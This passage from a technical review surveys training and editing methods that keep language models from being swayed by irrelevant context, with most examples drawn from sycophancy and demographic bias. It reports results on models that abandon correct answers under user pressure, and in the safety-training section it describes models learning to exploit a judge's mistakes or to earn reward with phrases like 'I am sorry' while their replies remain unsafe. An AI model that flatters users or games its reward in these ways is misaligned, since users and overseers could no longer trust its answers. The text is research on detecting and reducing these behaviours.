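Ordinary GRPO made the model more helpful but also widened the differences in how it treated the groups. Of the five trained models, this one had the largest gap between groups on DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. It also had the lowest accuracy on questions where equal treatment is correct.

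The reward model is partly responsible. It scored identical responses about 0.24 points higher on average when the prompt mentioned a white or male user. A uniform increase would be harmless, because GRPO compares responses only within one prompt. But responses written for white users gained 0.33 points from the white prompt, while responses written for black users gained only 0.15. Half the difference, 0.09, is a bonus for matching the response to the user's race. The bonus for gender is 0.15. GRPO therefore rewards the model for tailoring its answers to race or gender even when they are irrelevant.

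### Matching the average reward

Demir and colleagues tried four objectives. Response matching penalizes differences between the next-token probabilities under the two prompts, so it also penalizes harmless differences such as "he" and "she". Reward symmetrization scores each response under both prompts, after swapping words such as "he" and "she", and uses the average. This doesn't penalize unequal scores, so a response that scores 10 and 2, for an average of 6, beats one that scores 5 under both prompts.

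Reward expectation matching compares the average reward μ of responses to prompt x with the average reward μ′ of responses to its counterpart x′. It adds the loss

L = ½(μ − μ′)²

whose gradient is

∇L = (μ − μ′)∇μ − (μ − μ′)∇μ′

The reward model is fixed, so μ depends on the weights only through the probability π(y | x) of each response y. Because ∇π = π ∇log π,

∇μ = the average of r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) over responses sampled from the model

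Training can therefore reduce L by changing the reward of each sampled response in proportion to the gap times the response's own reward. Two refinements make this practical. The estimate of the gap leaves out the response in question, which would otherwise influence its own weight. The method also measures each reward relative to the others in its group, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The reward for response i to prompt x becomes

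GRPO reward − α(r̄₋ᵢ − r̄′)(rᵢ − r̄₋ᵢ)

Here r̄₋ᵢ is the average reward of the other responses to x, r̄′ is the average for x′, and α is 0.1. Suppose these averages are 5 and 3. A response to x that scores 6 loses 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2, and one that scores 4 gains 0.2. For x′ the correction has the opposite sign, so above-average responses gain. The penalty narrows the gap both by improving the worse set of answers and by making the better set worse. Only the ordinary GRPO reward counteracts the second effect.

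### Why both answers need the same prompt

This objective assumes that a reward of 5 means the same thing under both prompts, but nothing in the reward model's training ensures that. Given a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻ to the same prompt, the training loss is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where σ converts log-odds into a probability. Only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt appears. Adding 2 to every reward under x leaves the loss unchanged but raises μ − μ′ by 2. Reward expectation matching would then make the answers to x worse, even if the model already treated both users alike.

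The fourth objective repairs this by comparing both sets of answers under one prompt. Let τ swap the gender or race words in a response. The loss is

½[avg r(x, y) − avg r(x, τ(y′))]² + ½[avg r(x′, y′) − avg r(x′, τ(y))]²

Suppose the model gives a woman and a man the same advice, and the reward model scores it 3 under her prompt and 5 under his. Comparing 3 with 5 wrongly suggests that the answers differ in quality. Each term instead compares the two answers under one prompt. Both score 3 under hers and 5 under his, so both terms are zero. If the model tailors its advice to each user, and the answer written for each user scores higher than the other under that user's prompt, both terms are positive.

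Three language models judged the open-ended answers on four criteria: whether the substance, the tone and the assumed ability of the user would stay the same for the other group, and whether the answer commented on the detail unprompted. Ordinary GRPO scored lowest on all four and the same-prompt objective scored highest. Rewards on other questions were similar. The judges' agreement beyond chance was only fair, although averaging over many answers reduces the noise.

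Response matching did well on tests with fixed answer choices but much worse on open-ended questions. For example, a model trained with it described a female change-management executive as a "Gender Expertise & Inclusion Champion" but gave her male counterpart no such role. The two answers started out alike and then diverged. A penalty on each next token is apparently better at keeping one-word choices consistent than long replies.

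The objectives slowed the growth of the bias during training, but none stopped it. The same-prompt objective matches only average rewards, so two different pieces of advice with equal averages would satisfy it. It constrains what the model writes through a single number and does not constrain how the model arrives at it.

To test whether the model could still use relevant details, the researchers trained on a mixture of prompts and applied the objectives only to pairs whose differing detail was labelled irrelevant. Where the detail mattered, judges' scores fell under ordinary GRPO but stayed near the starting level with either reward symmetrization or the same-prompt objective. But on multiple-choice questions that require different treatment, the same-prompt objective was less accurate than ordinary GRPO, and its DiscrimEval gap ended up as large as ordinary GRPO's. Using the labels therefore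 preserved some of the model's ability to respond to relevant details, but reduced the gain in invariance.

### When some contexts are easier to check

Training scores are often more reliable in one environment than in another. If a harmful request appears as a multiple-choice question, a simple rule can check the answer. If it appears inside a role-play, another model has to judge the reply, and the model being trained may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls the versions that a rule can check "anchors".

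The loss-variance penalty from the work on risk extrapolation treats all versions alike. If R_a is the loss on anchors and R_o the loss on open-ended versions, the objective is

½(R_a + R_o) + (λ/4)(R_a − R_o)²

With λ = 4, R_a = 0.1 and R_o = 0.6, the objective is 0.60. If the model gets worse on the anchors, raising R_a to 0.3, and doesn't improve on anything else, the objective falls to 0.54. Wang and colleagues prove that a direction of parameter change with this harmful effect exists whenever the anchors have the lower loss and λ exceeds 1/(R_o − R_a), except in special cases such as perfectly aligned gradients.

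The replacement penalizes (R_o − R_a)² but treats R_a as a constant when computing the gradient, so the penalty can act only on the open-ended versions. Consistency training gives the model a clean response to copy, but here the anchor supplies only a score to reach. If the open-ended score is higher than the anchor's, the penalty pushes it down, on the assumption that the model is fooling the judge. This could also punish real success. The problem of scale also returns, because a rule scores the anchors and a model scores most of the other versions, so equal scores may not mean equal quality.

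Each method trained Qwen-2.5-14B on the same groups of prompts, which covered harmful requests, moral dilemmas and school mathematics. The table gives the percentage of new groups in which the model handled every version correctly. Different models and procedures produced these new groups. GSPO is a variant of GRPO.

| Training | Safety | Moral dilemmas | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.7 | 14.7 | 40.7 |
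| GRPO with loss-variance penalty | 8.8 | 3.7 | 42.5 |
| GRPO with anchors | 60.8 | 47.8 | 61.1 |
| GSPO | 16.7 | 19.1 | 54.9 |
| GSPO with loss-variance penalty | 12.8 | 11.8 | 45.1 |
| GSPO with anchors | 63.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 |

This is a strict measure. GPT-5.2 handled 85% of the individual safety prompts correctly but got every version right in only 26% of the groups. The loss-variance penalty worsened five of the six results. Anchors improved all of them except mathematics with GSPO. Rules can already check most of the mathematics prompts, so anchors have less to add there.

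In a stress test, the researchers rewarded open-ended replies merely for containing phrases such as "I am sorry". The model earned nearly full reward both with ordinary GRPO and with anchors, but a stricter judge found its replies unsafe only with ordinary GRPO. It isn't obvious why anchors helped, since the penalty becomes small once both kinds of prompt earn high rewards.

The evidence for a change inside the model is weak. The objective itself constrains only scores. At the last token, the average distance of each version's vector from its group's centre fell from 86.5 to 71.5, but it would also fall if every vector became shorter.

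### Suppressing updates that conflict

Another approach compares environments before their updates reach the weights. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, had GPT-4.5 rewrite each problem for mathematics, medicine, law and science while keeping its logical steps. They then trained Llama-2-7B, an old and small model, on the written solutions. For each weight, the method computes the gradient in all four domains and replaces the average gradient ḡ with

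ḡ · exp(−τV)

where V is the variance of the four gradients and τ is 0.5. If the gradients are 2, 2, 2 and 2, the variance is zero and the update stays at 2. If they are 4, 0, 4 and 0, the average is still 2, but the variance is 4 and the update shrinks to 0.27. The method then compresses the result to fit a small adapter.

On four reasoning benchmarks with unfamiliar kinds of material, the method averaged 77.0% accuracy, compared with 63.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, 66.7% for IRM, 67.3% for the loss-variance penalty and 71.2% for the best of the other baselines. If these results held up, even IRM would have a modest advantage over ordinary fine-tuning on language models.

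The paper's reported results deserve little weight. Averaging the four domains' gradients without suppressing any is almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, yet it scored 75.1% on a benchmark where ordinary fine-tuning scored 65.1%. Removing one component of the method lowered accuracy by exactly 3.2 points on each of three benchmarks. The paper also reports that the adapter has 83 million weights, but the design it describes would have about 17 million.

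The formula also depends on the size of the gradients. If the four gradients were 0.04, 0, 0.04 and 0, the method would keep 99.98% of the update. Gradients for single weights in a large network are usually smaller than that, so without rescaling the method should barely differ from plain averaging.

The underlying idea comes closer to constraining a mechanism than reward matching does, because it restricts which weights training can update. But it assumes that the logic and the shortcuts are held in separate weights, which Cheng and colleagues concede is unlikely in large models. Domains can also conflict without a shortcut being involved, since a medical problem may require changes to weights that process drug names when a legal problem does not.

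### Taking the surface out of the question

If a detail should not affect the answer, the surest protection is to remove it before the model reads the question. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, do this for the events that a logic problem mentions. In their causal picture,

events → prompt ← logical structure → answer

The structure alone determines the answer, but training text links certain events with certain answers. A model trained on many texts about smoking and lung cancer may use that association instead of the premises.

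Their method asks GPT-4o-mini to replace each event with a placeholder, then assigns random capital letters to the placeholders. "The husband sets the alarm" might become "A = 1". The researchers fine-tune a model on the rewritten questions and rewrite every test question in the same way. They don't compare labelled environments during training, but the random letters serve the same purpose as having many environments, because no letter can stay correlated with an answer.

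They trained Qwen2.5-3B on a deduction test (PrOntoQA) and a causal reasoning test (CLadder), and compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning on the original wording. The test questions involved familiar events, implausible combinations of events, or random strings in place of names. The table gives percentage accuracy when the models also learned to write out their reasoning.

| Training | Deduction: familiar | Deduction: implausible | Deduction: random | Causal: familiar | Causal: implausible | Causal: random |
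|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 100 examples | 99.5 | 70.8 | 79.0 | 68.0 | 68.9 | 62.7 |
| Letters, 100 examples | 87.5 | 82.5 | 81.0 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 69.4 |
| Ordinary, 90% of the data | 100.0 | 74.0 | 83.8 | 95.4 | 95.7 | 88.1 |
| Letters, 90% of the data | 99.5 | 93.0 | 96.8 | 93.1 | 94.6 | 88.6 |

On the deduction test, ordinary fine-tuning reached 100% accuracy on familiar events but still failed on about a quarter of the implausible ones, regardless of the amount of data. Using letters removed most of that gap. With only 100 examples, it also lowered accuracy on familiar events by 12 points, presumably because the model could no longer use associations that happened to be right. On the causal test with most of the data, letters made little difference because ordinary fine-tuning did equally well on familiar and implausible events, leaving little bias to remove.

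Replacing the names can help even without training. GPT-4o-mini scored 61.3% on deduction questions with implausible events and 78.0% on those with random strings.

This method constrains the computation more directly than the other trained methods in this section, because the model can't use event names it never receives. But the guarantee depends on how well the rewriting model recognizes what is irrelevant. In Jake's problem, it could safely replace "Jake" and "his brother" with letters but would have to keep the amounts. Deleting the user's opinion would also delete any evidence in it. The weights may also keep the old association, which could then affect answers whenever someone skips the rewriting.

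*CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) also trains without separate environments, by adding distracting text to the prompt. Arpit argues that training must vary both irrelevant text and text that hints at an answer, because learning to ignore one kind does not teach a model to ignore the other. On school mathematics problems, training on either kind worked well for that kind but less well for the other, and training on both worked better. If this holds more widely, training on rude greetings would not protect Jake's answer from a user's guess.

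### Asking the model for other perspectives

These methods need someone to choose the environments in advance. Lopez-Paz's idea of letting the model suggest them has four steps, which start when it receives a question:

1. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change its answer.
2. Have it answer from each perspective, with written reasoning where possible.
3. Show it all the answers and ask what is invariant across them.
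4. Optionally, train it on the question paired with that common answer.

A technique called self-consistency samples many answers to one prompt and takes a majority vote. Here the prompt changes, and every perspective must support the answer. If nine perspectives lead to B and one leads to C, a majority vote returns B, but the model should decline to answer because the answers have no common core. When several answers are long, their common part may be a statement that the model would have been unlikely to give from any single perspective.

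Besides the difficulty of optimizing IRM's exact objective, the main reason Lopez-Paz gives for its weak record is that a label carries only a few bits of information, so many different internal rules fit the same labels. A language model's written reasoning carries much more information. A classifier's output of "waterbird" doesn't show whether it used the bird or the background, but a language model may write that it sees water and therefore infers a waterbird. When two answers to Jake's problem disagree, the model could look for the step where they differ, perhaps where one leaves out the $5.

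This works only if the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer, as he says himself. Earlier evidence is discouraging, since GPT-3.5 seldom mentioned the suggestions it followed. A model asked to compare its own explanations would often miss such suggestions.

He also admits that the result can be no better than the perspectives the model generates. Exposing errors that all of them share requires different models, retrieved documents or real-world experiments. The user's remark raises a smaller version of this problem. If "I believe the answer is (B)" is part of the question, every perspective includes it, and it may influence all the answers. To catch this, the model would have to list the remark in step 1 as something to vary, which means recognizing the cue before it affects any answer.

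The proposal is a sketch and includes no experiments. Steps 1 to 3 leave the weights unchanged, so they can filter what the model tells the user but can't protect a computation inside the model. Step 4 does change the weights, and Lopez-Paz suggests using it to keep models up to date, with unrelated groups of users as the environments. He warns against using time periods, because a new fact would then look unstable and the model would discard it. Step 4 could strengthen any error that every perspective shares, because it trains the model on its own consensus answer, which is a form of consistency training.

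## Can a model be edited so that context no longer reaches the answer?

The training methods described so far mostly set a goal and leave the choice of which weights to change to the training process, whereas editing starts from particular parts of the model. For Jake's problem, an edit should weaken the path by which "I believe the answer is (B)" reaches the answer and leave the path from $15 to $30 unchanged. Zeroing an opinion head, as in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, is a crude way to weaken the opinion's path, and it lowered Llama's score on clean prompts by up to 6 points. Other methods remove a direction from the activations, push the activations against that direction, or retrain a few components.

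### Erasing a direction

Linear erasure changes activations so that a linear classifier can no longer detect a concept, such as the presence of a user's suggestion. The method in *LEACE* (2023) has four steps:

1. Collect activations from prompts with and without the concept.
2. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction.
3. Find the direction that separates the two groups' averages, and remove each vector's component along it.
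4. Undo the rescaling.

For a yes-or-no concept, the whole calculation reduces to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Here μ is the overall average, δ is the difference between the two groups' averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how pairs of them vary together.

Suppose an activation has two numbers and the user's remark always adds 2 to the first. With the invented values below, μ is (0, 0), δ is (2, 0), and the formula simplifies to r(x) = (x₂/2, x₂).

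| Prompt | Original | First number set to 0 | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, clean | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Question 1, cued | (2, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Question 2, clean | (−2, −2) | (0, −2) | (−1, −2) |
| Question 2, cued | (0, −2) | (0, −2) | (−1, −2) |

Both edits make the clean and cued vectors identical. But setting the first number to 0 also erases the difference of 2 between the questions in that number, which later layers might use. LEACE keeps this difference. Its average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for setting the number to 0, and no affine edit (a linear map plus a constant) can remove the concept with a smaller change. However, LEACE also changes the clean vectors, so it could alter answers that had nothing wrong with them.

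LEACE guarantees that the two groups have the same average afterwards, so no linear predictor of the concept can beat a constant guess on cross-entropy or any other convex loss. But a simple cutoff can still classify runs better than guessing. Suppose one number is 0, 0, 0 and 4 in four clean runs and 1 in each of four cued runs. Both averages are 1, so LEACE removes nothing, yet a cutoff at 0.5 sorts seven of the eight runs correctly. A single neuron in a later layer can apply such a cutoff. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the similar point that linear scores can still rank one group above the other when the averages match.

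The same paper distinguishes erasing a concept overall from erasing it within each class of the task. Suppose a remark raises an activation when B is correct and lowers it by the same amount when B is wrong. The activation's overall average can then be the same with and without the remark, even though the remark changes the activation on every question.

An experiment in *LEACE* erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognized their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the edited representations raised the gap to 0.158. A gap can remain because LEACE equalizes the average representations of men and women across all professions combined, while the gap is measured within each profession. To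 help retain information the task needs, a variant called SPLINCE preserves the covariance between the activations and the task's correct labels while erasing the concept.

In a transformer, erasing the remark at one layer isn't enough, because later heads can copy it again from the remark's own tokens. *LEACE* therefore also describes "concept scrubbing", which fits and applies an eraser at each layer in turn, using activations already edited at the earlier layers. Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA-7B raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. So the erased directions mattered to the model's predictions, but a model without grammar isn't useful. These experiments did not try to erase a user's opinion, which is a narrower target.

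### Steering against the cue

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, or subtracts it, each time the model runs. In the example above, subtracting (2, 0) from the cued vectors restores the clean ones exactly. Subtracting it from the clean vectors shifts them by the same amount in the opposite direction, so steering needs a detector that turns it on only when the cue is present.

Another form of steering, shown in the third column of the table, deletes each vector's component along the direction. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this is a special case of LEACE, and the best possible linear erasure if the activations average zero and vary equally and independently in every direction. Real activations don't meet these conditions, so deletion usually removes more than necessary.

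*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) applies steering to models that abandon a correct answer after the user disagrees. The researchers trained linear probes on different parts of Gemma-3 and Llama-3.2 and steered along the directions the probes had learned. Steering a few attention heads in the middle layers reduced these reversals more, and more reliably, than steering the residual stream or the feed-forward networks. Just before the model's second answer, these heads attend more to the user's disagreement and less to the earlier conversation. The researchers did not test wider side effects, such as changes in writing style.

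### Choosing heads by their stability

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *CAUSM*, bring the theory of invariance directly into an edit. They look for a representation Z that satisfies

X_P ⊥ Y | Z

where X_P is the user's stated preference and Y is the answer. This is ICP's null hypothesis with the preference in place of the environment label. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Freeze the model and give each attention head an adjustable weight.
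2. Search for a replacement for the user's remark that changes the model's loss as much as possible.
3. Adjust the head weights to reduce the loss on the original prompt plus γ times the gap between the two losses.
4. Alternate between steps 2 and 3, then use the weights to rank the heads by how strongly they relate to sycophancy.
5. Either remove the top ten heads, or steer the top 48 against the difference that the remark makes to their output.

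The gap in losses is a poor proxy for the condition, because a model could get Jake's problem right only with the remark and another problem right only without it, and the average losses would still match. The condition also assumes that a user's preference contains no information about the correct answer, which is false whenever the user knows something about the problem.

Li and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, adding four kinds of user remark, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure". Average accuracy rose from 40.2% to 47.2% with the ten heads removed and to 48.1% with steering. For the kind of remark with the lowest accuracy, it rose from 23.2% to 31.0% with the heads removed and to 32.5% with steering. The same steering raised Llama's accuracy on MMLU after the user asked "Are you sure?" from 29.6% to 56.2%, but Qwen-7B's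 fell from 58.5% to 57.0%. Steering changed Llama's ordinary predictions more than removing the heads did, with a KL divergence from the original model of 0.56 compared with 0.24.

### Tuning only the located heads

A permanent edit has to change the weights. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that located the opinion heads, introduced pinpoint tuning, which retrains a few heads and freezes everything else. To choose the heads, they replaced each head's output on "I don't think that is true, are you sure?" with its output on "I do think that is true, are you sure?" and measured how much less the model favoured an apology. They then trained only the most influential heads, using conversations in which the model stands by its correct answers and revises its wrong ones.

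The table gives results, in per cent, for Llama-2-13B, an old model. The first column of figures shows the share of correct answers the model kept when challenged, and the other two show its accuracy on reasoning and arithmetic questions.

| What the training changed | Correct answers kept | Reasoning | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.9 | 64.2 | 33.9 |
| All weights | 84.1 | 60.9 | 25.3 |
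| 64 located heads | 86.7 | 65.3 | 35.5 |
| 64 random heads | 74.1 | not reported | not reported |
| Small adapter across the whole network | 79.7 | 66.0 | 37.9 |

Pinpoint tuning beat full training on all three measures, although code generation fell from 23.2% to 20.7%. Location explains only part of this advantage, since tuning random heads produced about four fifths of the gain in answers kept. The adapter, which did not use location information, preserved other abilities at least as well, so most of the protection seems to come from keeping the change small.

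The edit hardly transferred to another kind of cue. When the user stated a view before asking the question, the model's rate of agreement fell only from 83.5% to 81.3%. This fits the later finding that stated opinions and "Are you sure?" act through largely different attention heads in some models.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) retested pinpoint tuning on SmolLM3-3B, adjusting 32 of its 576 heads with small adapters. On 100 true-or-false questions, the share of answers that changed when the prompt included a misleading statement fell from 24% to 3%. But under a different instruction, which also asked the model to predict how often people would answer "true", the tuned model was 12 points less accurate than the original with the misleading statement and 15 points less accurate without it.

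Mytsyk and colleagues conclude that tuning so few heads on one format taught the model a behaviour tied to that format. Some of the fall may come from formatting errors, since they counted unreadable answers as wrong. A comparison model improved under both instructions when they trained it on the same examples without restricting the heads. However, they also trained it at a lower learning rate, and they ran each method only once.

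Attention heads are fairly large units, and *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes a version that works on individual neurons. A probe on sparse autoencoder features scores the neurons, and training updates only the weights attached to the highest-scoring ones. Neuron-level circuits vary a lot from prompt to prompt, so a set of neurons found with one wording may miss those that matter with another.

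### Training a model to pass swap tests

The edits above specify what to weaken. Interchange intervention training, which *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced, specifies what to keep. It turns the swap test from causal abstraction into a training objective. For Jake's problem, it would work like this:

1. Take the earlier causal model of the problem, in which M is the money Jake had after the gift, and choose a place in the network for M. Nothing in the causal model depends on the user's remark.
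2. Run the network on the second question, where M is $20, with a user's remark attached. Save the values at the chosen place.
3. Insert those values into a run on the original question.
4. Train the network to give the causal model's answer, which is now $40, or D.

The total loss is

L = L_task + λ · L_swap

L_swap is 1.39 if the network gives D a probability of 0.25 after the swap, and 0.22 if the probability is 0.8. This loss rewards the network for putting the right amount in the chosen place and for keeping the user's opinion out of that place.

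*On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes a version aimed only at invariance. The two inputs differ only in something irrelevant, so the swap should not change the output. However, if the swap replaces all of a layer's activations, the later layers receive exactly what the second input would have given them, so the objective amounts to training for consistent outputs. It constrains the mechanism only if the swap replaces part of a layer.

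*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) notes that if the swap loss reaches zero, the network provably implements the causal model. Training covers only a sample of the input pairs that the proof covers, so a new wording could still break the structure. The method also needs a causal model of the task, which is easy to write for arithmetic but not for most of what people ask. Researchers have used the method to predict blood sugar in people with diabetes and, in *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (2022), to teach language models about spelling. Neither application involves resisting a user's opinion, so this method has the least evidence here, even though it best fits the goal of protecting a computation.

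### Does knowing the location help?

Pinpoint tuning assumes that the parts that carry a cue are the right parts to change. The dispute over this began with research on editing facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit at a located site doesn't show whether edits work better where the localization is stronger, whether the site is necessary, or whether another site would work better. Its main finding was that the best layer for editing a fact is largely unrelated to the layer identified by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. This is possible because all layers add to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can supply or cancel information that another layer provides.

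Later results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that write by filling in blanks. In one, LLaDA, the layers that tracing picked out were also the best to edit (a correlation of 0.98). In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, although three ways of locating the fact agreed.

The layer where tracing locates a fact can also depend on the wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and at layer 20 for a third phrasing. An edit to a single layer would therefore protect some phrasings more than others.

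*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) tests this more directly on AI agents that had made mistakes and received human corrections. In five model families, researchers used the corrections to train either all the layers or only those that patching had identified. In Qwen, training only the identified layers reduced the number of adjustable weights from 15 million to 3.3 million. This narrower training helped in some families but not in others. The researchers also wrote down two rules for predicting when it would work, based on how deep the important layers are and how entangled the decision is with writing style, but both rules failed on new families.

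Comparing an edit with the same kind of edit at random locations is essential, but the comparison can be unfair. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reports that steering 16 heads chosen by probes made a model's answers more truthful, while steering 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. But a head that barely predicts truthfulness also gives a noisy steering direction, so the random heads may have failed because their directions were poor rather than because they were the wrong heads. In pinpoint tuning, where training finds the best change for whichever heads it is given, random heads did much better.

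Li and colleagues' ranking also doesn't separate the heads sharply. A user's opinion raises the log-probability of a sycophantic response, and they measured how much removing heads in groups of eight reduced this increase. Removing each of the ten highest-ranked groups reduced it by roughly 0.06 to 0.07, but removing each of the ten lowest-ranked groups still reduced it by about 0.03 to 0.045.

### Other routes, and good advice

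Blocking one path may not be enough if other components can take over, as they probably did when Pandey disabled heads in a 70-billion-parameter model. A change in behaviour also doesn't prove that a path is gone. Pandey used DPO to cut sycophancy by 93% in Mistral-7B and 46% in Gemma-2-2B. Afterwards, a probe transferred between sycophancy and false statements as well as it had before, within a margin of 0.05 AUC that Pandey had set in advance. The training had changed what the models did with the signal, and later training might change it back.

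An edit that succeeds completely has a different drawback, which is that the model can no longer use correct suggestions. Take the earlier example in which a model gives its preferred option a probability of 0.6, and suppose that option is right 60% of the time. If users are right 70% of the time, a model that makes the best use of their suggestions will be too, but one that can't detect them will be right only 60% of the time. Erasure causes this loss by design, since it removes the same direction whether the user is right or wrong. Fine-tuning doesn't have to, but Ma and colleagues found that training models only to avoid giving in often made them worse at accepting corrections.

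### A test for edits

These objections suggest a test with five parts. The researcher should set the passing scores in advance and repeat the whole test on an edit of the same size at random locations.

1. **New wordings and positions.** Put cues that the edit never used before the question, after it and after the model's first answer. Include a different kind of cue, because Arpit found that resistance to irrelevant text transfers poorly to hints about the answer, and vice versa.
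2. **Correct cues.** Report correct and wrong suggestions separately, and vary how much support they have. An unsupported guess may deserve no weight, but a reference note that corrects a mistake does.
3. **Answer-changing controls.** Put "Sorry, Jake spent $10, not $5" where the user's opinion stood, and check that the answer moves from C to D.
4. **Unrelated abilities.** Test other tasks and output formats, and report how many individual answers change, not just the average score.
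5. **Patching after the edit.** Patch every head again, not only the edited ones, to see whether the cue has found another route. Then move the $20 from one question into another, as before, and check that the answer still becomes $40.

The table applies these five parts to the three sets of results on sycophancy that come with enough detail.

| Edit | New wordings and positions | Correct cues | Answer-changing controls | Unrelated abilities | Patching after the edit |
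|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinpoint tuning, Chen and colleagues | Tested; almost no transfer to stated opinions | In part; challenges to wrong answers | No | Yes; mostly preserved | Yes; the top five heads lost influence |
| Pinpoint tuning, Mytsyk and colleagues | New instruction only; failed | No | No | No | No |
| Head reweighting, Li and colleagues | Yes; mostly improved | Included, but averaged with wrong ones | No | Only drift in next-token predictions | Attention maps only |

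The entry for correct cues in the first row comes from comparing overall accuracy before and after a challenge. Chen and colleagues' edited model was right 47.0% of the time before the challenge and 47.6% after it, even though it gave up about 13% of its correct answers, so it must have corrected roughly one wrong answer in eight. When they repeated their patching after the edit, the influence of one head had fallen from 3.8% to 0.6%. This is the best evidence that any of these edits weakened the intended path. But they patched with the same kind of challenge that they had trained on, and the edit barely changed how often the model agreed with stated opinions, so those opinions evidently still reached the answer by some path.
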